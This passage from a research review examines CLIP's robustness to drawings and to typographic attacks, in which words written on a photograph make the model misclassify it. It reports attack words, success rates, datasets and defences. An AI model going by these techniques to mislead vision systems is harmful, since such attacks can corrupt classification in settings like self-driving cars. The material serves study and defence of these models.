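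They then removed this advantage by deleting every LAION image that was more similar to a test sketch than that sketch's closest ImageNet training image was. They compared images by the cosine similarity of their embeddings from an existing CLIP model. In total, they deleted 8.3 million of 201 million images. A new CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet Sketch, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the full set. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that test from 72.9% to 69.5%.

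The model trained without the look-alike sketches had 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet and 44.8% on ImageNet Sketch. The trend line predicts about 14% on ImageNet Sketch for a model with that ImageNet accuracy, so the model's effective robustness was still about 31 points. Look-alikes therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's robustness. But the procedure left most drawings in the data. For example, it could remove sketches of dogs that resembled a test picture but leave sketches of cats, cars and chairs.

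A later study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed drawings as a category. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. They counted a picture as natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs do, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified, as in most sketches, paintings and graphics. They labelled mixed cases ambiguous. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of a de-duplicated LAION, or about 16 million images, and at least 6.4% of a set from the 2023 study that contained no look-alikes of images from any of six tests.

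The researchers kept 57 million natural images, trained a ViT-Base CLIP on them, and compared it with CLIP models trained on equally large sets containing renditions. The table gives average accuracy over five photographic tests and seven rendition tests.

| Training images (57 million) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million natural images replaced with renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
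| random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by almost half but barely changed accuracy on photographs. After the researchers removed pictures of the wrong kind from the test sets, the model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% on renditions, compared with 39.6% for the model trained on a random sample. The ratio between the two scores was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not close the gap.

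These results also help explain CLIP's lead on ObjectNet. On ObjectNet and two other photographic tests, the natural-only model had as much effective robustness as a model trained on all of LAION. Varied photographs are therefore enough to make a model robust to unfamiliar photographs, and CLIP does not need to link photographs with drawings to achieve this part of its gain.

Models trained on photographs learn something useful for recognizing drawings. Their 17.8% accuracy is far above guessing, although some of it may come from drawings that slipped through the filter. The classifier's precision was set at 98%, which allows for about a million wrongly sorted images among 57 million. But Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the more photographs a model had learned from, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Their conclusion that training on web data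 creates an "illusion" of generalization to new styles is therefore too strong if it means that nothing carries over from photographs to drawings. The filter classed pictures that consist mainly of text as ambiguous, so the natural-only set should also be useful for studying how training data affects typographic attacks.

### Drawings of things seen only in photographs

A model trained without drawings has had no chance to learn how drawings relate to photographs. A fairer test of abstraction is to train a model on photographs of cats and dogs, but sketches only of cats, and then test whether it can recognise a sketch of a dog.

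Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, ran this test on small CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They trained the models on captioned ImageNet photographs and on DomainNet, which shows the same categories as clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They varied the styles and categories in training while keeping the datasets at comparable sizes, and always tested the models on sketches of the same categories.

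| Training pictures besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| none | 19.5% |
| sketches of other categories on the label list | 19.2% |
| four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| four other styles, and sketches of other categories on the label list | 28.1% |
| four other styles, and sketches of categories not on the label list | 36.9% |
| four other styles, and sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

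Adding the other four styles together with sketches that included the tested categories raised accuracy from 19.5% to 44.3%. The four styles alone gave 43% of that 24.8-point improvement, although the model was trained on no pictures from the sketch collection. Adding sketches of unrelated things to the four styles raised the share to 70%. This is good evidence of abstraction, because the model had to combine what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about the object from other kinds of picture. However, the styles overlap, since clip art and doodles have something in common with sketches. Some of the added styles also helped much more than others.

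Training on sketches of other categories on the label list did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of assigning any sketch to one of the categories it had seen as sketches. When they replaced those sketches with sketches of things not on the label list, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. The replacements also came from a different collection, so removing the shortcut may not account for the whole increase.

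This ability was limited for doodles. A model trained on all the styles classified 50.7% of doodles correctly if it had seen doodles of the category in training, but only 1.7% if it had not. The researchers first suspected that the captions caused this gap, because half of them named the style. Removing the style names moved the embeddings of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the unseen categories fell to 0.7%. The image encoder still used a more distinct set of neurons for doodles than for the other styles. An image encoder can therefore give a doodle and a photograph similar embeddings even if it processes them largely separately, and in that case what it learned from photographs doesn't transfer to doodles.

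The styles that transferred shared more features inside the network. Kempf and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find the most important features for each category in each style. Adding varied styles to the training data increased the overlap in these features by about 4 percentage points for sketches and 7 for clip art. Abstraction could explain this, but the varied data could also have raised the overlap and the accuracy separately. Nobody switched off the shared features to see whether accuracy fell.

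Kempf and colleagues give language a larger role than Fang and colleagues did. Ordinary classifiers also improved when trained on more styles, but CLIP still did better. Kempf and colleagues suggest that its richer captions may be responsible, though they cite other work rather than testing this themselves. Fang and colleagues may have missed such a benefit because their caption experiment used photographs, and captions can link drawings to photographs only if the training set contains both.

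### Changes that help or hurt CLIP

Tests such as ObjectNet change several things at once. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) separates these changes using ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's test photographs labelled for visual factors such as pose and lighting. For each factor, it compares a model's accuracy on the affected photographs with the accuracy expected from the model's overall score.

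The pattern was the same as in the researchers' larger study, with CLIP models ahead on six of ten factors and behind on pose and partial view. The six include shape, texture, colour, objects that look larger or smaller than usual, and unusual subcategories. CLIP models did about as well as the others on unusual backgrounds. Despite their weakness on pose, CLIP models lead on ObjectNet, which includes odd viewpoints. This may be because ObjectNet's photographs also come from a different source, and CLIP's advantage with such photographs outweighs any difficulty with angles.

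The training source mattered here too. Models trained on LAION were more robust to changes in shape than those trained on OpenAI's dataset, but less robust to changes in pose and background. The trend was the same for LAION subsets of 80 million to 2 billion images, which is consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the kind of data matters more than the amount.

CLIP may recognise drawings partly because it relies on shape, since a sketch keeps an object's outline but loses most of its texture. Tu and colleagues tested whether models prefer shape by using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. CLIP models chose the shape more often than other models. In the larger study, they trained a ViT-Base CLIP further on ImageNet. The share of correct answers based on shape fell from 0.575 to 0.401 with an ordinary classification loss, but only to 0.561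 with a contrastive loss on the same images. Matching pictures with text therefore seems to preserve the preference for shape, even if that preference first came from varied data. The experiment did not test whether it also preserves accuracy on drawings.

There is less evidence for newer contrastive models. Tu and colleagues report that SigLIP improves robustness but has poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that its confidence is a poor guide to how often it is right. Kempf and colleagues repeated their training experiments with SigLIP's loss and got results consistent with those for CLIP. These studies do not show how robust SigLIP 2 and other models from 2025 and 2026 are. A high score on ImageNet Sketch would not be enough to show that a newer model is more robust, because the model may simply have been trained on more sketches.

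### Abstraction, varied data or both

A contrastive model trained only on photographs recognised drawings less well than one trained on both, so abstraction across styles depends first on varied data. But data alone does not explain how Kempf and colleagues' models recognised sketches of things they had never seen as sketches. CLIP does better on drawings because varied pictures teach it features that several styles share, and those features let it recognise some new combinations of object and style. Direct examples still work better, and the features do not always carry over, as the results on doodles show. On new photographs, varied data seems to be enough.

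Developers of contrastive models can therefore strengthen or weaken the useful side of OpenAI's suggested double-edged sword through their choice of training pictures. For drawings, they can do this with almost no effect on accuracy for photographs.

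## Written words that override the object in the picture

CLIP learned to read while learning to match pictures with captions. Alec Radford, who developed the model, noticed this first. When the OpenAI team found that CLIP used text in pictures to classify them, he proposed trying to mislead the model with words. Chelsea Voss ran the tests and confirmed that the attacks worked, according to the list of contributions in Goh and colleagues' study of multimodal neurons. Recognising a spider from a photograph, a drawing or the word "spider" helps a model when all of them refer to the same thing. A typographic attack exploits this by putting the word on a picture of something else.

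### From a neuron to an error

One of CLIP's multimodal neurons responds to finance. Pictures of piggy banks activate it, and so does the string "$$$". "Piggy bank" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and in ordinary photographs an active finance neuron is good evidence for it. But dollar signs activate the neuron whatever else the picture contains, and OpenAI reported that they could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

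Goh and colleagues looked for more attacks of this kind by searching for neurons sensitive to particular text. A neuron for waste containers, for example, also responded to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". They also tried ImageNet's shorter category names by brute force and found that "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod", "shark" and "library" worked well.

To measure how often the attacks succeed, they wrote the same text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in a consistent lettering style. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's top answer to the target category. They tested RN50x4, the mid-sized CLIP model whose neurons they had studied.

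| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a success rate of 97%. Without any added text, the model classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly. Covering part of each photograph with text could cause some errors by itself, but the covering alone would not lead the model to one particular category out of 1,000.

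"Trash" and "meow" are more informative than "shark" because neither is part of its target category's name. The model must have learned that trash goes into waste containers and that cats meow. The rates come from a linear classifier on top of CLIP's image features, not from zero-shot classification. This classifier doesn't use the text encoder, so the confusion must be present in the image features.

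The researchers could use a neuron's responses to choose words that caused misreadings, which supports the idea that recognition and misreading share a mechanism. This does not prove it, because they changed the picture rather than the neuron, and the added text must have affected many other neurons too. The brute-force search also shows that someone can find a good attack without knowing about the neurons.

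### A chihuahua with "pizza" written over it

One of Goh and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a chihuahua. Without added text, CLIP gave "Chihuahua" a probability of 17.5% and "Miniature Pinscher" 14.3%, with much of the rest spread over other dog breeds. With "pizza" written over the photograph eight times, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%. "Pretzel", "broccoli" and "hot dog" were also among the top answers, although the picture contained no food, so the written word also raised the scores of things related to pizza.

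An example of zero-shot classification with three labels shows how such a flip can happen. The cosines below are invented, and the probabilities are calculated from them using CLIP's scale of 100.

| Label | Cosine before | Probability before | Cosine after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chihuahua | 0.270 | 55.0% | 0.240 | 1.8% |
| miniature pinscher | 0.268 | 45.0% | 0.231 | 0.7% |
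| pizza | 0.180 | 0.007% | 0.280 | 97.5% |

The picture's single embedding has to represent both the dog and the writing. In this example, the writing moves the embedding towards "pizza" and slightly away from the two breeds. The dog is still recognisable in the sense that "chihuahua" scores higher than "miniature pinscher", but "pizza" now scores higher than both. Each 0.01 that "pizza" gains over "chihuahua" in cosine similarity multiplies its odds against "chihuahua" by $e$, or about 2.7. A lead of 0.04 therefore gives odds of $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, close to the ratio of 83.7 to 1.5 in the real example.

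The model can therefore give a wrong answer with high confidence. It assigned 95.5% to "iPod" and 0.2% to "meerkat" for a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times. These scores don't show that the model failed to detect an animal.

### Size, spelling and the choice of labels

Within weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Noever and Noever (2021), in *Reading Isn't Believing*, tried many variations by hand and described CLIP's tendency as "read first, look later". Writing "bike" in small letters on a photograph of a Model T lowered the model's confidence but didn't change its answer, while writing "oxcart" in larger letters did. Surrounding text also weakened an attack. "Meat loaf" written on an empty crossword puzzle changed the answer, but when the puzzle was full of other words, the letters had to be larger to have the same effect.

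A written word can override the object without matching a label exactly. An apple with "beetle" written on it was classified as "bee", the nearest label on the list. Some misspelled words also overrode the object, but others did not. In other cases CLIP went by the picture, as when Noever and Noever wrote "alphabet" in letters made of spider web and it answered "spider web". These are single examples chosen by people looking for interesting failures, so they suggest what might matter but don't show how often each effect occurs.

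*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) tests 579 words taken from ImageNet's category names and reports two attack success rates. The untargeted rate counts any wrong answer on a photograph that the model had classified correctly without the text. The targeted rate counts only answers that give the written word. The targeted rate better measures how often the word overrides the object, because an untargeted error can also happen when the text hides part of the object or makes the picture unusual.

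In *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) added random strings, half of them English words and half meaningless letters, to ImageNet photographs. The accuracy of a ViT-Base CLIP with 32-pixel patches fell from 56.7% to 33.0%. Few of the strings can have named one of the 1,000 categories, so most of the errors were probably untargeted, meaning that the model chose a wrong label other than the written text. Text can therefore reduce accuracy considerably even when the written word is not in the label list, so removing a likely attack word from the list would only partly solve the problem.

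In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) wrote wrong category names on pictures from ten datasets, including pets, cars, flowers, food and satellite images. The average accuracy of a CLIP model fell from 61.6% to 34.6%. They found the same weakness in RegionCLIP, a system built on CLIP that locates objects in a picture, so the weakness is not limited to classifying whole images.

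### Photographs of labelled objects

Adding text to a picture by computer is easy, but the results may not hold for a handwritten label in an ordinary room. So four research groups have photographed real objects with misleading labels. The counts below come from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which presents the largest of the four datasets.

| Dataset | Photographs | Kinds of object | Misleading words |
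|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT (2022) | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| Materzyńska and colleagues (2022) | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| RTA-100 (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM (2025) | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

PAINT is named after a defence that Ilharco and colleagues developed, and Azuma and Matsui created RTA-100. The number of different words matters as much as the number of photographs. In Goh and colleagues' test, one text succeeded on 95% of the photographs and another on 36%, so a dataset with eight words could make a model look much more or less vulnerable than it is. With only 110 photographs, a single picture changes the score by almost a percentage point.

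The groups also give the model different sets of labels to choose from. Azuma and Matsui use all the object names and all the written words in a dataset, while SCAM uses only the name of the object and the word on the note. Using only two labels isolates the conflict between the object and the word, but it also makes recognition very easy. When nothing in the picture suggests a taxi, a model can choose "clock" over "taxi" even if it recognizes clocks poorly.

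Nine people took SCAM's photographs with different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. Each photo shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word handwritten on it. Some of the words, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn", would matter for self-driving cars.

Every photograph has two edited copies. In the clean copy, the researchers painted over the writing in the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In the synthetic copy, they put the same word back in a standard computer font, in the colour of the original ink. Comparing a photograph with its clean copy shows the effect of the writing alone, because the object, the background and the note stay the same. The older datasets don't include matched copies like these.

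### How often contrastive models choose the written word

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 contrastive models. On average, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on images with handwritten words than on the same images without the words, and 36 points lower when the words were in a computer font. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Image encoder | Training data | Clean twin | Handwritten word | Computer font |
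|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| ViT-Base, 32-pixel patches | OpenAI | 96.5% | 60.8% | 33.6% |
| ViT-Large, 14-pixel patches | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-Large, 14-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | WebLI | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-Large model fell from 99.1% to 40.1% on SCAM. It labelled 60% of the photographs with the written word instead of the object, although each contained only one word on one note. Under the same two-way scoring, it scored 40.0% on PAINT and 36.9% on RTA-100, so the result does not depend on SCAM's choice of objects and words.

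The average loss of 26 points understates the problem for competent models. Thirteen of the 99 models were trained on small datasets and scored only 73% to 91% on the same pictures without the writing. The writing barely affected them, presumably because they could hardly recognize text. Excluding the twelve that scored below 90% raises the average loss to about 30 points.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are a good substitute for real ones. Their data support this, except that synthetic attacks overstate how often handwriting fools a model. Among models that scored above 90% on the clean versions of the photographs, the handwritten word fooled the average model on 359 photographs. The computer font fooled it on 341 of those and on another 154, probably because a clean font is easier to read than handwriting.

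Researchers are still studying this failure. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) give the example of a picture of a cat that CLIP labels a goose because "Goose" is written over it. Their paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tests a defence on five CLIP models and four sets of typographic attacks. Westerhoff and colleagues also found the failure, to varying degrees, in generative vision-language models.

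### What predicts vulnerability

OpenAI's CLIP models did worse than others of every size. The training data seem to be a large part of the reason. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (Cherti, 2023) compares OpenAI's ViT-Large model with one of the same design trained on LAION-2B, a public set of captioned web images. The two are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, at 75.5% and 75.2%, but the LAION model is 22 points better on SCAM's handwritten notes.

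How developers filter their data also matters. *DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool, a collection of captioned web images made for comparing filters. The researchers trained the same model with the same procedure on differently filtered versions of it. One filter keeps pictures with a high CLIP score, which is the cosine similarity an existing CLIP model finds between a picture and its caption. In Westerhoff and colleagues' tests, a ViT-Base model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7% on the handwritten notes, while one trained on pictures with high CLIP scores scored 71.2%.

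The scores for that filter came from OpenAI's ViT-Large model, which is easily misled by text. Westerhoff and colleagues suspect that the filter passes this weakness on. If a picture has the words of its caption printed on it, a model that responds to text will give the pair a high score, so the filtered data may contain unusually many such pictures. LAION's filter also uses CLIP scores, but from OpenAI's ViT-Base model with 32-pixel patches, which text misleads less. The model trained on CommonPool with LAION's filter scored 79.2%, between the other two. This fits the explanation, although LAION's filter differs in other ways, such as its threshold.

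Patch size is another factor. Westerhoff and colleagues report that models with smaller patches are generally more vulnerable. They show this for six models trained on LAION-2B, but those models also differ in overall size. Their full results allow a cleaner comparison between ViT-Base models trained on the same data with different patch sizes. The table gives these models' accuracy on the handwritten notes. The MetaCLIP datasets come from Meta.

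| Training data | 32-pixel patches | 16-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60.8% | 39.7% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 79.9% | 60.8% |
| DataComp-1B | 79.3% | 68.4% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 68.9% |

The models with larger patches did better in five of the six cases. A square picture 224 pixels wide divides into 49 patches 32 pixels wide or 196 patches 16 pixels wide, and the finer patches may make small letters easier to read. Capturing the letters in more detail does not always make a model more vulnerable, though. Among the SigLIP models with 16-pixel patches, the one that takes pictures 512 pixels wide scored 85.7%, compared with 81.4% for the standard version.

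SigLIP models were among the most robust, with scores from 81% to 90% for those trained on WebLI, Google's own collection of web images. It is hard to tell whether SigLIP's loss function explains this, because OpenAI's models were trained on different data. Westerhoff and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the loss from that of the data by comparing SigLIP and CLIP models trained on the same multilingual captions. SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%, but each average covers only two models. Nearly all the difference comes from the larger pair (73.9% and 61.4%), while the smaller pair differs by about one point. Their list of tested models includes no SigLIP 2 models.

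The same caution applies to the comparison between OpenAI's vision transformers, which averaged 43.6%, and its ResNets, which averaged 35.8%. The transformer with 32-pixel patches accounts for most of that lead, since the other three averaged 37.9%, only about two points above the ResNets.

The number of parameters did not predict vulnerability. The largest LAION-2B model, ViT-bigG, scored 70.9%, eight points more than the much smaller ViT-Large. Simply making a contrastive model bigger is therefore unlikely to cause or solve the problem.

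In the dataset, accuracy fell as the sticky note took up more of the picture, which agrees with Noever and Noever's example of the car. However, nobody varied the size of the notes while keeping everything else fixed. A larger note may also leave less room for the object, so the effect may not be due to legibility alone.

### Whether robust models recognise less

If models that resist written words are also worse at recognising objects, this would support a trade-off in the second sense, a correlation across models. The CommonPool models are suitable for checking this because they share a design and a training procedure. The next table combines *DataComp*'s accuracies on ImageNet and six related tests, including ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, which contain drawings and other art, with Westerhoff and colleagues' results for handwritten notes. All the models are ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches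 and were trained on 1.28 billion examples, counting repeats. The last row assumes that the model Westerhoff and colleagues list as "datacomp_l" used *DataComp*'s combined filter.

| Filter on the training data | ImageNet | Six related tests | Handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.9% | 37.8% | 88.7% |
| English captions, minimum caption length and image size | 51.6% | 42.3% | 90.1% |
| captions that name ImageNet categories | 56.1% | 46.5% | 91.8% |
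| pictures that resemble ImageNet's | 57.2% | 45.4% | 91.0% |
| LAION's filter | 55.3% | 45.3% | 79.2% |
| highest 30% of CLIP scores | 57.8% | 47.4% | 71.2% |
| pictures that resemble ImageNet's, with high CLIP scores | 63.1% | 50.8% | 80.1% |

Filtering for pictures resembling ImageNet's and filtering for high CLIP scores gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 57.2% and 57.8%, but the model trained on the ImageNet-like pictures was 20 points better on the handwritten notes. Filtering by category names in the captions improved on the unfiltered pool in every column. At this scale, developers could make a model more accurate without making it more vulnerable by choosing the right filter.

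The six related tests matter because the supposed trade-off is between robustness to text and abstraction, not just accuracy on ordinary photographs. On the six tests, the model with the best score on the notes averaged less than a point below the model with the worst score on the notes. But only two of the six tests change the style of depiction, so the average is an imperfect measure of abstraction.

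The filters that gave the most robust models still produced weaker classifiers than the best models available. With ten times as much training, the combined filter gives a ViT-Base model with 73.5% accuracy on ImageNet, according to OpenCLIP's documentation. That model scored 68.4% on the notes, about 12 points below its counterpart in the table. Longer training on more data thus made the model both more accurate and more vulnerable, probably because it got better at reading text as well as recognizing objects.

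Models with much less training show the same pattern in an extreme form. ViT-Base models with 32-pixel patches, trained a tenth as much as those in the table, scored 90% to 91% on the images with handwritten notes, practically the same as on the clean versions. But the *DataComp* models at that scale reach only 18% to 30% on ImageNet. Their apparent robustness is of little use because, although the written word rarely misleads them, they don't recognise many objects. SCAM's scoring hides this because the model only has to choose between two unrelated labels, which takes little knowledge.

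Filtering makes a difference for large, well-trained models too. ViT-Large models trained on 12.8 billion examples gave the following results.

| Filter on the training data | ImageNet | Handwritten notes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| LAION's filter | 75.5% | 74.9% |
| highest 30% of CLIP scores | 76.4% | 57.6% |
| pictures that resemble ImageNet's, with high CLIP scores | 79.2% | 60.4% |

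LAION's filter raised ImageNet accuracy by three points without reducing robustness. Selecting the examples with the highest CLIP scores added less than one more point and lowered accuracy on the images with notes by 17 points. The most accurate model was again not the most vulnerable, but it was much less robust than the top two.

Across the CommonPool models, recognising objects well and being misled by words are somewhat correlated, mainly because both increase with training. However, models of nearly equal accuracy can differ by about 20 points in how often they choose the written word. The SigLIP models trained on WebLI fit this pattern, with more than 99% on the clean twins and more than 80% on the notes, although two-way scoring makes the first figure easy to reach.

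## Why the model reads, and where in the network it does so

Contrastive models learn to read because web captions often repeat words that appear in their pictures, so reading lowers the training loss. For example, a shop may list a book under the title printed on its cover. "Reading" here means only that the model gives a picture of a word an embedding similar to that of the same word in a caption.

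Suppose a batch contains 100 book covers, one of them titled "Sourdough at Home". A model that recognises only that the picture shows a book can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 100 captions. The correct caption gets 1%, and the pair adds $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6, to the loss. A model that matches the printed title to the same words in the caption might give the correct caption 99%, and the pair then adds only 0.01.

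Nothing in the loss favours recognising the object over reading the title. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the softmax gives to caption $j$ for picture $i$. Leaving aside the rescaling to length 1, the gradient of the loss for choosing picture $i$'s caption is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\left(-\log p_{ii}\right) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(y_i-\sum_j p_{ij}\,y_j\Big)$$

Training moves $x_i$ against this gradient, towards its own caption and away from the weighted average of the batch's captions. The update depends only on the embeddings, so letters and shapes have the same effect if they produce the same match. Once $p_{ii}$ is close to 1, the two terms nearly cancel and the pair barely changes the model. A model that has matched the cover by its title therefore gains almost nothing from learning to recognise the loaf of bread drawn on it.

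### Captions that repeat printed words

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a text-recognition program over nearly two billion images from LAION-2B and compared the text it found with each image's caption. They found text in 54.6% of the images, and 61% of those had what they called a parrot caption, meaning one that shared at least one word with the text in the picture. This measure is generous, since a single shared "the" is enough. Across the whole dataset, 15% of caption words appeared in the picture, or 30% when near matches were included to allow for misread letters.

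In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) sorted 500 LAION pairs by type by hand. They built artificial pairs of each type, added them to a small training set and measured how accuracy changed on a test with ten ImageNet categories. The last column gives the change in accuracy per million added pairs.

| What matches the caption | Share of LAION sample | Effect of adding such pairs |
|---|---|---|
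| the object, in a picture without text | 46.7% | +0.23 |
| the object, in a picture with unrelated text | 9.8% | +0.24 |
| both the object and the text | 19.1% | +0.27 |
| only the text | 20.7% | −0.89 |
| nothing | 3.7% | −0.80 |

In about a fifth of the sample, the only way to match the image to its caption was to read the text in the image. These pairs harmed object recognition as much as pairs with wrong captions did. Text in the image did no harm when the object also matched the caption.

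LAION's filter, which discarded pairs with low CLIP scores, probably raised the share of parrot captions. When Lin and colleagues painted over all the text in LAION pictures, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297. When they instead painted over areas shaped like another picture's text, it fell only to 0.326, so most of the drop came from losing the words. Printed words can thus lift a pair over the filter's threshold, which supports Westerhoff and colleagues' suspicion that a filter based on CLIP scores passes on CLIP's susceptibility to text in images.

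However, web data contains such pairs even without a CLIP filter. In Conceptual 12M, which its developers filtered with rules, 37% of the images contained text and 6% of caption words appeared as text in the image.

### Training with and without such pairs

To test how these captions affect a model, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on equal-sized subsets of LAION-2B. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 trained on three million pairs.

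| Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| random selection | 20.4% |
| no text in the picture | 22.8% |
| text in every picture | 7.1% |
| text, but none of the caption's words | 19.3% |
| text that includes at least 30% of the caption's words | 3.1% |
| text that includes all of the caption's words | 1.2% |

Pictures with text were almost as useful for training as a random selection if the caption did not repeat the text, so the repetition caused most of the harm. Part of the effect may come from caption length, because captions that appear in full in the picture tend to be short and carry less information. Excluding text also helped with more data. A ViT-Base model trained on 12 million pairs reached 37.0% when the pictures had no text and 31.4% when they were selected at random.

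High CLIP scores were a poor guide to which image-caption pairs were useful for training. Lin and colleagues painted over the text in images and selected pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 and pairs whose score rose. The first group had an average original score of 0.376, compared with 0.319 for the second. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on the first group reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet, while one trained on the second reached 18.1%.

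Maini and colleagues wanted to keep pictures in which both the object and the text match the caption. Their filter, T-MARS, fills the text areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, scores the altered picture against its caption and keeps the highest-scoring half of the pairs. Training then uses the original pictures. With a pool of 64 million pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 32.5% on ImageNet, compared with 26.3% when trained on the whole pool and 29.1% with a filter that removes every picture whose text overlaps with the caption. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 25.7%, slightly worse than no filter.

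The filter is still rough. In the hand-sorted sample, it removed 95 of the 103 pairs in which only the text matched, but also 50 of the 96 in which both matched.

Removing text from the training data weakens reading. Lin and colleagues selected 107 million LAION pairs without detected text and trained a new CLIP model on them. They measured the cosine similarity between pictures of single words on a plain background and the same words as text. It averaged 0.163 for the new model, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's ViT-Base model and 0.368 for one trained on LAION-2B. A model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs scored 0.268, so the smaller training set does not explain the difference.

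This reading ability helps with some tasks. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, a model that both matches and generates text, on selections of three million pairs, then fine-tuned it for other tasks, including finding the right picture for a caption that mentions text in the scene. The version trained without text in its pictures ranked the right picture first 31.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% after training on a random selection and 70.1% after training only on pictures with text. On ordinary captions the order reversed, and the scores were 50.0%, 48.9% and 42.9% respectively.

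How well a model reads seems to be separate from how much weight it gives to a word beside an object. The ViT-Base model trained on LAION-2B matches pictures of words better than OpenAI's, yet the OpenAI model chose the written word more often on SCAM's handwritten notes. This comparison is loose because cosines from different models are not on a common scale.

### Is the task ambiguous?

On one view, a model that answers "pizza" for a photo of a chihuahua with "pizza" written over it has made no mistake. Both words describe something in the picture, and a caption on the web might use either. The training loss rewards a match with the caption, whichever part of the picture it describes. The user wants the name of the animal, but a list of labels doesn't specify that.

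The types of pair in the LAION sample fit this view. In 19.1% of the pairs the object and the text agree, so the model can use either, and Maini and colleagues say it is unclear which it would prioritise. Pairs in which only the text matches the caption favour reading, while pairs with unrelated text favour the object. The unrelated text is often a website name, though, so these pairs may teach the model to ignore watermarks but not words such as "pizza". Training therefore gives mixed evidence about which to follow when an object and an ordinary word disagree.

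If the task is merely ambiguous, the picture's embedding should still contain the object's identity, and a clearer prompt should bring it out. Azuma and Matsui's defence can test this because it adds a learned vector, the Defense-Prefix, to the text of each label and leaves the image encoder unchanged. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained such a prefix for a ViT-Large model. Accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs of labelled objects rose from 50.6% to 82.8%. Since the pictures' embeddings had not changed, they must already have contained the identity of many objects that the model had got wrong. On RTA-100, which has many more objects and words, accuracy rose by only 7.8 points. The object's identity may be harder to recover there, or a single prefix may be too crude to recover it.

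Azuma and Matsui also tested the prefix by using CLIP to steer an image generator towards a prompt. Without the prefix, the generator responded to prompts such as "peas" and "corn" with pictures of the food that had its name written in them. With the prefix, the pictures still showed the food, but the letters were nonsense. These few examples suggest that the ordinary text embedding represents both the food and its written name, and that the prefix weakens the link to the written name.

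Most wrong answers name the written word. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) report that a ViT-Huge model named the object in 46.1% of Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs and the written word in 53.3%, which leaves less than 1% for all other answers. On RTA-100, the figures were 53.4% and 42.0%.

Ambiguity can account for answers that repeat the written word, but not for the errors that Materzyńska and colleagues' random strings produced, or for the higher scores of "broccoli" and "hot dog" on the chihuahua picture. Nor would a person find the label "a photo of a pizza" ambiguous. Text also changes the embedding in ways that no interpretation of the question would justify.

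### Layer by layer

Hufe and colleagues looked for the point in the network at which the written word becomes available. They wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories. For every layer of several OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-Base to the much larger ViT-bigG, they then trained two linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes

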